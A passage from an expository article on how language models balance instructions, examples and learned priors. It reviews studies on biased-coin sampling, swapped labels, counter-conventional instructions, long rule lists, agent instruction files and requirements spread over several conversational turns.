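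This should be less of a problem for language models further trained to follow instructions. Wenliang and colleagues point out that a user can ask such a model for a sequence with 70% ones, a case their theory doesn't cover. But Xiao, Zenn and colleagues found in *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) that a plain description of a coin is often not enough. They told models the probability of a 1 and asked for a single 0 or 1, repeating the request 100 times for each of 101 probabilities.

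When the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, the share of ones from Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, was off by 25 percentage points on average. A perfect sampler would be off by about three points by chance. The model could judge whether a set of 100 flips matched a given probability. Stating the probability of a 0 as well adds no information, yet one wording that did so halved the error to 12 points. The best wording differed between models, and asking for longer reasoning didn't reliably help. A different procedure reduced Llama's average error across four wordings from 20 points to six. The researchers showed the model a flip from an ordinary random number generator and asked whether to accept or reject it, given the target probability.

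It is uncertain how training to follow instructions affects prompting more generally. Wenliang and colleagues suggest that it may even out a model's prior over some kinds of task, which would make plain prompts work better. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this for tasks where the prompt has to move the model to a new pattern, such as one person's answers to a survey. They compared the original and instruction-trained versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. On these tasks, the extra training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On tests of general knowledge and ability, where examples only have to bring out something the model already knows, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. One explanation they propose is that the training gives models very strong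 priors, which are hard to override with examples.

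## Instructions and examples that go against what the model has learned

A specification can be clear to a person and still conflict with what a model learned in training. The conflict can be about what words mean. Tong and colleagues imagine a company that labels its ticket-routing records "operation: Atlas", after an unrelated open-source project. Everyone in the company understands the label, but a model whose training data contained the name only in connection with that project will treat the label as evidence for the wrong task. The conflict can also be about habits, as when a user asks for advice in one plain paragraph and gets a bulleted list.

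### One misleading label or many

A misleading instruction can appear once at the top of a prompt, be repeated word for word in every example, or take a different form in each example. The company that writes "Atlas" in every record is repeating the same label. A prompt that pools examples from several companies, with private labels such as "triage_acme" and "route_7G", has a different label in each example.

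For an instruction that appears once or as copies, Tong and colleagues bound the error as follows, provided that the number of demonstrations N is large enough:

|M − P| ≤ β e^(−αN) + ε

Here M is the probability the model gives an answer, and P is the probability the intended task gives it. The rate α measures how quickly the demonstrations separate the intended task from the hardest rival to rule out. It is half the KL divergence per demonstration between those two tasks, and the halving allows for demonstrations that happen to distinguish them less well than average. The factor β combines everything that does not depend on N, such as the prior odds and the effect of the instruction. The last term, ε, is the gap between the real model and an ideal Bayesian learner.

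An instruction that provides c nats of evidence against the intended task multiplies β by e^c, which has the same effect on the first term as removing c/α demonstrations. If α is 0.25 and c is 5, the instruction offsets 20 demonstrations, whether the prompt contains 30 or 300.

If each example has its own misleading instruction, the exponent contains the sum of their penalties, which grows as the prompt gets longer. The table gives the log odds for the intended task against one rival, starting from even odds, when each example adds 0.5 nats.

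| Misleading instructions in the prompt | Log odds after 10 demonstrations | After 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One, or copies of it, costing 3 nats in total | +2 | +22 |
| A new typo in every tenth example, costing 3 nats each | +2 | +10 |
| A different one in every example, costing 0.6 nats each | −1 | −5 |

With ten demonstrations, the first two prompts look equally good, but the typos continue to cancel part of the evidence as the prompt grows.

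A transformer's design doesn't guarantee that it will count copied instructions only once. Tong and colleagues trained small transformers on prompts in which the demonstrations fitted every task, so only the instructions carried evidence about the task. When the training data contained groups of copied instructions, the model's response grew with the number of distinct instructions, and the number of copies had no detectable effect. The response per distinct instruction was nearly four times as large when every instruction in training was drawn separately. This is weak support for the theory because the responses were tiny. With copied instructions in the training data, each distinct instruction shifted the log odds by about 0.0003 nats, although it was designed to carry 1.3 nats of evidence.

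### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on how the model extends its scoring of familiar instructions to one that training never paired with the task. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so a straight line connects a familiar instruction for the task to the unfamiliar one. Tong and colleagues assume that the model's scores for the tasks change smoothly enough along this line to give a finite score at its end. The usual components of a transformer are smooth enough for such an extension to exist. The penalty may still be very large, and nothing ensures that the extended scores reflect what the user meant.

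The bound also gives little information if ε is large. To measure this gap, Tong and colleagues trained small transformers on three arithmetic tasks for which they could calculate the ideal learner's predictions, then moved the instruction away from the familiar ones. In the table, a distance of 1 is the typical distance between two familiar instructions, and the gap is the largest difference in the probability of any answer.

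| Distance from a familiar instruction | Gap with 1 demonstration | Gap with 64 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

For instructions close to familiar ones, the transformers stayed fairly close to the ideal learner. For less familiar instructions, the gap between them was larger after 64 demonstrations than after one. In an ideal learner, 64 demonstrations would have outweighed the strange instruction, but the transformers did not reliably behave like one. The theorem is therefore most useful for instructions that differ only slightly from what the model knows.

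A test on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gives some idea of how a real model behaves between two instructions. Tong and colleagues gradually moved the embeddings from "Perform addition modulo 17." to "Perform subtraction modulo 17." The log probability of the correct sum changed more than five times as fast in the middle half of the path as in the quarter nearest "addition". Small departures from the familiar instruction had little effect, but further along the path the model's interpretation changed quickly.

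### Sums with the wrong sign

Tong and colleagues also compared consistent and varying mismatches in Qwen3-235B. They gave the model 1 to 50 worked examples, then a three-digit addition problem whose correct answer was always 1345. In one version, the examples used the plus sign. In another, they all used a multiplication sign although the results were sums, as in 234 × 152 = 386. In the third, each example used a multiplication, division or minus sign chosen at random, and the results were again sums.

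The researchers recorded the log probability of each correct digit and how much it changed with each added example. With plus signs, it hardly changed. With multiplication signs throughout, it changed a lot at first, then recovered and became steadier with more examples. With random signs, it stayed low and unstable, with large jumps even near 50 examples. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters showed the same pattern with larger swings.

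This result agrees with the distinction between fixed and accumulating costs, but the test covers a single answer and includes no figure for how often the model was right. Nobody outside Alibaba knows how often the training data contained sums with the wrong sign, so the test can't confirm that these examples were outside the training data.

The random signs may also have failed because Qwen3 gave little prior weight to the rule that the numbers are always added, whatever the sign. Someone who saw 234 × 152 = 386 and 518 − 211 = 729 could soon work out this rule, and a variety of signs would make it clearer. A learner that gave the rule reasonable prior weight would not count the signs against it. The result therefore suggests an error in the model's prior as well as in its reading of the signs. The test measured the digits directly, so it doesn't show whether the model could have found the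 rule by reasoning in writing.

### Stated odds and observed flips

Examples can also convey something that a model fails to pick up from a plain statement. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used biased coins to compare examples with plain statements. They tested open models of up to about 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral, and read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from each model.

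Every model favoured heads when given no information about the coin. The researchers then added a sentence stating how often the coin comes up heads. Models without instruction training generally still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0% or 100%. In a separate family of models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models were no better at using the statement.

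Showing the models a series of flips worked much better than stating the bias. In Llama 3.1, as few as three flips brought a clear improvement, and more flips helped further, although even 100 did not fully convey the bias. A reader who trusts the prompt would learn more from the stated percentage, because 20% is exact, while an estimate from 100 flips of such a coin has a standard error of four percentage points. One possible reason the flips worked better for the models is that pretraining directly rewards a model for continuing a sequence, whereas using a stated percentage requires it to connect words with its own output probabilities. In the earlier test by Xiao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters also sampled poorly from stated probabilities, which suggests that the problem is not confined to very small models.

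Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin's chance of heads from 75% to 25% after the first 50 of 100 flips. Bayesian updating that assumes a fixed coin didn't fit the models' predictions well. It fitted better, in some cases almost perfectly, when it was modified to multiply the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ after each new one. The best value of γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.47 for its instruction-trained version.

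At those values, the latest flip carries about 12% and 53% of the total weight in a long prompt. A learner that forgets so quickly can't settle on a bias of 20%, because each new flip pulls its prediction up or down. Some forgetting is sensible when the coin changes, so the same models may forget less when the evidence is stable. Instruction training lowered γ in two of the three pairs that Gupta and colleagues list, but raised it from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral, although they write that such training generally lowers γ.

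These models behaved very differently from Feder and Urbanke's transformer, which was still influenced by old evidence long after the task had changed. With a low-γ model, the last few examples in the prompt may matter more than all the others combined.

### Instructions that contradict trained habits

The second stage of training teaches a model conventions as well as how to follow instructions. People who write the training answers usually format advice as a list, add comments to code and answer questions correctly. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can set such conventions aside when a prompt asks them to. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, across 23 subjects. Other models grade the answers, and their grades agreed with human experts' in 98% of the cases checked.

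The table shows English scores for OpenAI's o3, which had the highest overall score, and for the versions of Qwen3-235B that do and don't reason before answering.

| Category | What the prompt requires | o3 | Qwen3, reasoning | Qwen3, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Notice that a question is faulty, such as one with no correct option | 57 | 6 | 35 |
| Intentional textual flaws | Include a set number of typos or errors | 88 | 57 | 36 |
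| Code without comments | Write working code with no comments | 83 | 80 | 85 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without lists or separate paragraphs | 68 | 58 | 22 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Get exactly five of ten easy questions wrong | 79 | 58 | 22 |
| Instructional induction | Avoid the standard method on a problem that resembles a classic one | 71 | 40 | 47 |
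| Mid-turn instruction modification | Follow instructions that change partway through | 85 | 65 | 59 |
| Counterfactual answering | Answer within constraints that contradict the facts | 82 | 69 | 52 |
| Overall | | 76 | 54 | 40 |

The non-reasoning version of Qwen3 ranked fifth among the models compared on IFEval, a widely used test of ordinary instructions, but fifteenth here. How well a model follows common instructions is therefore a poor guide to how it handles unusual ones.

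Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps. It raised Qwen3's overall score by 14 points in English and 27 in Chinese, but on faulty questions it lowered the score sharply in both languages, and it did the same for a smaller Qwen3 model. In one faulty question, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose how many they assemble in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. The prompt contains no unusual instruction, so the model has to question the task itself. In these models, reasoning seems to help with explicit strange requests, but not with noticing that an ordinary-looking request is wrong.

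Low scores don't always mean that the model followed habit instead of the instruction. A model may fail to include exactly three typos because it miscounts. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) describes a way to separate the two causes in small models, by giving them familiar tasks with an instruction that reverses the usual objective. Zhang and colleagues compare their requests to the puzzles in an IQ test, which measure a general ability through problems that nobody meets in daily life. The scores are from 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

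The formatting results are probably the most relevant to users. "Do not use a list" is unambiguous, so a human reader would learn nothing new from further examples or paraphrases. If the model still writes a list, the cause is the strength of its habit or the weight it gives to the instruction.

### Swapped labels

The most direct test of whether examples can override a learned meaning is to swap the labels. Every positive review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every negative review is labelled "positive". A learner that follows the examples should then swap the labels on new reviews too.

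In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 and several other models from OpenAI and Google 16 examples per label, with the labels swapped. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the examples should score well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with swapped ones, so it gave the swapped label more than three-quarters of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model only fell to the level of guessing. The researchers concluded that the ability to override a learned meaning emerges as models get larger.

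Instruction training weakened this ability. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% with swapped labels, while that of its instruction-trained versions never fell below the level of random guessing. Yet these versions were better at learning labels with no relevant meaning, such as "foo" and "bar". The training made the models better at learning from examples, but it increased their reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more.

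Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, were less optimistic about examples. They tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters, using as many examples as would fit in the prompt. When the labels opposed what the models had learned, performance levelled off before the models fully adopted the new labels. Additional instructions helped, but the researchers found no prompt that produced the desired behaviour. Yet Llama 2 learned an entirely new task from examples alone, identifying which of two of the researchers had written a private message, which it could not have known from training. The old meaning of the swapped labels was therefore the obstacle, since the models could learn a new relationship when nothing competed with it.

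Agarwal and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), reporting that prompts with hundreds of examples can override biases from pretraining, including the usual meaning of sentiment labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, cites the same paper as evidence that smaller models struggle even with hundreds of examples.

Part of the disagreement may come from where each experiment stopped. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* describes learning curves that are almost flat at first, rise steeply around a transition point and then level off. An experimenter who stopped before the transition could easily conclude that examples don't work. The researchers chose their persona questions partly because models learn them quickly, within 128 examples, so the transition could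 come much later for other tasks. A true plateau, as Kossen and colleagues describe, would instead mean that the evidence stops accumulating.

Krishna Kumar's own experiment covered eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and used up to eight examples. Its headline result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. The two labels always differ, so no answer can match both.

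The share of answers that matched the swapped labels is a more useful measure. For the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B with eight examples, it was about 52% on two sets of film reviews, 46% on hate speech and 28% on spotting duplicate questions. On the film reviews, one swapped example lowered ordinary accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. The model was still moving towards the new labels at eight examples. This is evidence that small models need more than eight examples, and it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that they can't learn the swap.

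*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even smaller models learned swapped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text. Every model tested did so, including two with only about 1.3 billion parameters that are not pure transformers. The models that rely on attention, the mechanism at the core of a transformer, gained the most from additional examples.

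The later results make a strict size threshold unlikely, and the number of examples a model needs to follow reversed labels seems to depend heavily on the task. None of these experiments used the leading models of 2026 or let a model reason in writing before it answered. A model that reasons this way could probably notice the reversal after a few examples, write it down and apply it, which would make the number of examples much less important.

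### Which kind of evidence wins

It is better to add examples when the model misreads the user's words or can't turn them into behaviour, as with the private "Atlas" label or the stated bias of a coin. The examples must be informative, and any misleading words in the prompt should at least be consistent throughout. Someone pooling examples from several sources should give them all the same label, even an unfamiliar one, before adding more examples.

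Because examples have such a strong effect, careless ones can override an instruction. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes work by Camassa and Shiller in which models saw repeated examples that contradicted an instruction, then stopped following the instruction and followed the pattern in the examples. Scores on standard capability tests poorly predicted which models would do this. A user who asks for plain paragraphs but pastes in five old answers with bullet points may get bullet points back.

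Instructions work better than examples when familiar words can specify the task and the examples would fit more than one task. "Double the total if the hand contains a pair" states the rule of the family's card game in words that any current model knows, whereas scored hands could lead a model to double everything or nothing. In the earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, short explanations moved GPT-3 towards a disfavoured feature more than examples that separated it from the favoured one. A strong model may need no examples when the instruction explicitly asks for something rare, as o3's scores on typos and uncommented code suggest.

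Instructions and examples are not enough, even together, if the model discounts both. Kossen and colleagues combined swapped labels with extra instructions and still did not get the behaviour they wanted. A model that relies mostly on the last few examples gains little from a longer list, and a model with a strong formatting habit can keep it despite an unambiguous instruction. Sometimes the user can avoid the conflict by choosing labels with no relevant meaning. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, large models lost only a little accuracy when "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels.

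## What happens as requirements are added to a prompt

Current models can easily follow a single rule such as "double the total if the hand contains a pair", but working prompts often contain dozens of rules. A company that runs a travel assistant may want a friendly tone, no bookings, visa reminders and weather warnings in the same answer. When an answer breaks one of these requirements, the failure has three likely causes.

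The model may misread a new requirement because its prior or its likelihoods are wrong, as in the earlier example of "revert". The requirement may also conflict with another, as when a prompt asks for three quoted sources in at most 20 words. Or the model may understand all the requirements, and they may be compatible, but there are too many for it to follow at once.

A user can test for these causes. If the model breaks a rule when it is the only one in the prompt, the model has misinterpreted the rule or cannot carry it out. If it breaks the rule only when one particular other rule is present, the two conflict. If it follows the rule alone and in pairs but breaks it in a long list, the length of the list is probably the cause.

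### Small slips add up

Suppose a model follows each rule 98% of the time and its slips are independent. Its chance of following all n rules is then 0.98^n, which is 82% for 10 rules and 13% for 100. The model is as likely to follow the hundredth rule as the first, and it still follows 98 of the 100 on average. The fall from 82% to 13% is therefore not evidence about the model's prior. To follow all 100 rules 82% of the time, it would have to follow each one 99.8% of the time.

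Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested whether real slips combine in this way in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave ten models 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleep, with one to ten rules about things like keywords, length and punctuation. A program checked every rule, and they excluded combinations that no answer could satisfy. The two calculated columns in the table show the average success rate per rule raised to the tenth power.

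| Model | Success per rule, 1 rule | Success per rule, 10 rules | All ten, calculated from the 1-rule rate | All ten, calculated from the 10-rule rate | All ten, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, medium effort | 98% | 96% | 82% | 66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 87% | 66% | 25% | 19% |
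| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |

Harada and colleagues did this calculation more exactly, multiplying the separate success rates of the rules in each prompt. The result was off by only 2 percentage points on average when they used rates measured with all ten rules present, but by 34 points when they used rates measured one rule at a time. Slips are therefore close to independent, but they become more frequent as the list grows. GPT-4o's chance of a perfect answer fell from 94% with one rule to 21% with ten. It would have fallen only to 54% if the success rate for each rule had stayed at 94%, and more frequent slips account for the rest of the drop.

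Reasoning before answering reduced this effect. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 followed all ten rules twice as often as DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. o3-mini reached 78% at its highest effort setting. In one example, R1's written reasoning covered the rules one by one, with a plan for meeting each.

The results for single rules also suggest that habit was not the main difficulty. Almost all ordinary text contains commas, yet GPT-4o followed a ban on commas every time when it was the only rule. It did much worse on rules that involve counting, following a rule about the number of sentences 73% of the time and one about how often a given letter appears 62% of the time. A stronger test of the prior's effect would compare how quickly a model stops following rules that fit its habits with how quickly it stops following rules that oppose them as more rules are added.

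### Lists of up to 160 rules

Newer models can follow ten simple rules at once, but they still fail on much longer lists. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present and set features such as the first word, the closing sentence, the length and the number of paragraphs. The others required or banned particular words. The table shows how often an essay followed every rule, out of 160 essays per entry.

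| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% | 0% |

If Sonnet 5's mistakes were independent, its results would imply a success rate per rule of 99.4% with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. At a constant 99.4%, about 60% of its essays would have followed all 80 rules in the 80-rule prompts, but none did. The five harder rules made up half of the shortest list and only 3% of the longest, so the average rule was easier in the longer lists. The decline in success per rule is therefore real, although some of it may come from conflicts between rules, since a short essay has limited room for required words.

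Eliav also varied the layout of the rules and whether they appeared in the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, or in the user's message. No layout prevented the collapse. When 160 rules were moved to the user's message, the share of rules followed rose by 6.6 points for Haiku 4.5 and fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a placement that helps one model can harm another.

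### Rules that get in each other's way

Rules can interfere with each other even if an answer that satisfies them all exists. In a second test by Harada and colleagues, models wrote short Python programs under up to six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept every line to 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 2% of the time when all six applied. One of the other rules required the MIT License notice, a standard legal text. In its usual layout, one line has 78 characters, and a comment sign and a space bring it to 80. Harada and colleagues don't give this explanation, but if it is right, the model interpreted both rules correctly but didn't rewrap that line.

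In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) use the term "soft conflict" for a pair of rules that are difficult but not impossible to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words and not repeating any. They tested five open models on 538 questions with two to ten rules each, after excluding rules that contradicted each other. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88% of the rules when there were two and 66% when there were ten. For Mixtral-8x7B, the weakest model, the share fell from 56% to 39%. The models followed rules in the middle of the list no less often than those at either end.

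Elder and colleagues measured conflict between rules by giving a model each pair separately and counting how often it broke at least one. They added up these failures for each question and divided by the number of rules. The average score rose from 0.24 with two rules to 2.03 with ten, and they present this increase as part of the reason longer lists fail.

That rise comes almost entirely from how they calculate the score, because each rule has one other rule to conflict with in a list of two and nine in a list of ten. Dividing the scores by the number of other rules gives 0.24 for two rules and between 0.22 and 0.23 for every longer list, so the average pair is no harder in a long list. The score also counts a failure when one rule is difficult by itself, so it measures difficulty as well as conflict. Questions with higher scores had lower success rates, but the correlation weakened from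 −0.79 with two rules to −0.37 with ten. Elder and colleagues suggest that it weakened because some conflicts involve three or more rules, and because models also struggle with the number of rules itself.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) separates conflict between rules from the difficulty of each rule. It multiplies a model's success rates on two rules given separately, then compares the product with how often the model follows both at once. The study covered all 231 pairs of 22 rules. Fifteen pairs are logically impossible, such as an answer of at most 50 words and at least 150. Nine of these involve JSON, a strict data format that leaves no room for headings or bullet points. On about 12% of the other pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed significantly more often than expected from this product. For example, it always gave exactly five bullet points or included a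 section of assumptions when asked for only one of these, but it never did both together, although it could have put the assumptions in the five bullets.

Models followed a single rule about 96% of the time. When the researchers combined 20 rules at random, Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Most of these 20-rule lists included pairs of rules that can't both be followed. Based on the 15 such pairs that the researchers list, even the best possible answer would satisfy only about 82% of the rules on average.

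Pairwise conflict doesn't explain the differences between models. GPT-5-mini had fewer conflicting pairs, including impossible ones, than Sonnet or Gemini (36, compared with 41 and 48), yet its performance fell the most as the list of rules grew. Its weakness also depended on the task. With 20 rules on a programming task, it did about as well as Sonnet and better than Gemini.

Anand and Chattaraj then had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list without removing any rules, by grouping related rules, merging those that overlapped and stating which took priority in a conflict. Across lists of 8 to 20 rules, the share of rules followed rose by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini, with no clear effect for Sonnet itself. In a smaller test with 20 rules, the smallest model from each of three companies gained 6 to 9 points, while the largest from each gained at most 4, and two of those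 lost slightly. Stronger models apparently need less help organising the rules, but no model can follow two rules that exclude each other.

### Which requirements are worth stating

Every added rule makes the others slightly harder to follow, so it matters what the model would do if the user left a rule out. Yang, Shi and colleagues measured this in *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They collected possible requirements from published prompts, from brainstorming by GPT-4o and from errors in models' answers. For each task, they kept 20 requirements that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each main test prompt stated ten of the 20, in rotation, so that every requirement appeared equally often. Programs or a language model judged the answers, and the language model agreed with human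 judges 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their answers. These defaults directly show the models' priors. Models met 70.7% of unstated format requirements this consistently, but only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. Stronger models met more of the unstated requirements. On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when it was left out of the prompt.

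Defaults are also fragile. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3, performance fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed answers when the prompt didn't ask for them. Success on unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much between prompts as success on stated ones. A user who relies on a default may therefore lose it after an unrelated change to the model or prompt.

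Stating every requirement in the prompt is not a reliable solution either. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each was given alone, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but models also failed to meet others that had no obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's success rate at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points.

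GPT-4o's average success fell by about 0.8 points per added requirement between one requirement and 19. If the decline is steady, adding the nineteenth lowers success on the other 18 by about 14 points summed across them, or about 19 points for Llama. Stating a requirement raises success on that requirement by about 23 points on average, so by this rough calculation the nineteenth is still worth adding, but only narrowly. Adding a requirement that the model already meets by default still lowers success on the others but gains almost nothing, and 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' own prompts were of this kind.

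An automated search for the best set of requirements to state in Llama's prompt supports this. The search scored each prompt on all 20 requirements, including any the prompt left out. It dropped about half of the stated requirements, and average success rose by 3.8 points. Most of that gain came from product descriptions, while travel advice improved by less than one point.

### Instruction files for coding agents

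Many software projects now include a file, often named AGENTS.md, that gives AI coding agents background on the project and rules for working in it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested such files with four agents on 300 established programming tasks and 138 new ones. The new tasks came from projects whose developers had written such a file. The agents worked with no file, with a model-generated file or, on the new tasks, with the developers' file.

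Generated files lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 points on the established tasks and by 2 points on the new ones. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. However, generated files increased costs by more than 20%, because the agents ran more tests and read more files.

The agents followed the instructions. When the file mentioned uv, a package tool, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times when it didn't. The files changed the agents' behaviour but did not help them solve more tasks. Project overviews, which model providers recommend including, did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

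The study is a poor test of whether a file helps convey what developers want. For the new tasks, a model had already rewritten each request into a detailed specification, which left little for the file to add. The tests checked whether the program worked, so they could miss whether the agent followed a preference for a particular style or tool. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for specific conventions that the agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

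*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no clear benefit from the files with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without a context file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study had only 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other, too few to detect even a 30-point effect reliably. Its examination of near misses is more useful. In one, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri attributes this to a poor design choice, not to a missing fact about the project. If that is right, a longer description of the project would not have fixed it.

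The files may still make work more efficient. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner, although this result comes from five tasks.

### Requirements spread over several messages

People often add requirements over the course of a conversation instead of writing them at the start. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting 600 instructions for six kinds of task into smaller pieces. For example, a maths problem about making 60 snowballs became a question about when a boy will be ready, followed by messages about how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

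Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. Giving all the reworded pieces in a single message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the rewording was not the cause. Performance dropped even when the instruction was split across only two messages. The two reasoning models did no better than the rest. Splitting the instruction made models' best attempts only 16% worse, but it more than doubled the gap between their best and worst attempts.

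These results are strong evidence that a missing task is not the main cause, because the same models usually succeed when they get the same information in one message. An ideal Bayesian learner would reach the same posterior whether independent pieces of evidence arrived together or separately. Laban and colleagues trace the failure to models answering too early. The models fill gaps with assumptions, then rely on their earlier answers even after the user has supplied the missing details.

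Repeating the requirements only partly restored performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when all the requirements came in one message and 59.1 when they arrived separately. Adding a final message that restated them all raised the score to 76.6. Since that message contained the same information as the single message, the remaining loss of about 14 points came from the earlier conversation.

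In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the problem to the prior. They argue that a model fills gaps with what an average user would want, then treats the user's next message as approval of its guess. The simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption. If a model predicts that users will object to mistakes, it treats their silence as evidence for the wrong task, which is an error in the likelihood.

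This could explain why early guesses persist, but Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training cannot close the gap, because the conversation lacks the necessary information. The early messages do lack it, but the complete conversation contains every piece of the original instruction. Liu and colleagues also cite a constant loss of about 60% across models of different sizes. In Laban and colleagues' results, models kept about 60% of their performance, so the loss was about 40%.

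*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) provides direct evidence that training can close most of the gap between divided and complete instructions. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were trained to respond to an instruction split across messages as they would if they received it all in one. With split instructions, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Each model learned only from its own responses, so it could already do the tasks before this training.

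The problem persists in newer models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that answer questions using retrieved documents. The highest-scoring model, 5.6 Luna, lost 5.4 points on average when the question arrived in pieces and the search drew on the conversation so far. The loss was significant in 28 of 35 combinations of search method and dataset. The tasks and scoring differ from those of Laban and colleagues, so the smaller loss isn't a measure of how much models have improved.

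## Remedies other than more of the same specification

When requirements interfere with each other, a user can merge them, rank them or drop some. The right remedy for other failures depends on their cause.

| Cause of the failure | Possible repair | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The examples fit several tasks | Examples on which those tasks differ | The user has to think of the rival tasks |
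| The prompt lacks necessary information | Supplying it, or having the model ask | The user may not know what is missing |
| The task is new but made of familiar parts | Splitting it into steps | Someone has to find the steps |
| The task needs behaviour the model lacks | Changing the weights | Few users can do this, and the effect may be narrow |
| The target switches between tasks | Combining several prompts | Each prediction takes several runs |

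Tempering is not in the table because it can't add a missing task.

### Supplying what the prompt leaves out

Suppose someone asks a model "How many boys are in the third class?" but forgets to mention that there are three classes of 20 students, that half of all the students are girls, and that the first two classes have 15 and 12 girls. The answer, 17, follows from those facts, but no prior could supply them.

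Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, look for guidelines that remind users to include such information. Their method, AGOPS, develops a guideline for one kind of task from solved examples:

1. A "writer" model receives an incomplete question, its reference answer and a draft guideline, and writes a full prompt.
2. A filter rejects prompts that copy too much of the answer's text or state its conclusion.
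3. A "solver" model answers using only that prompt.
4. Another model revises the guideline in light of the solver's mistakes, and the cycle repeats.

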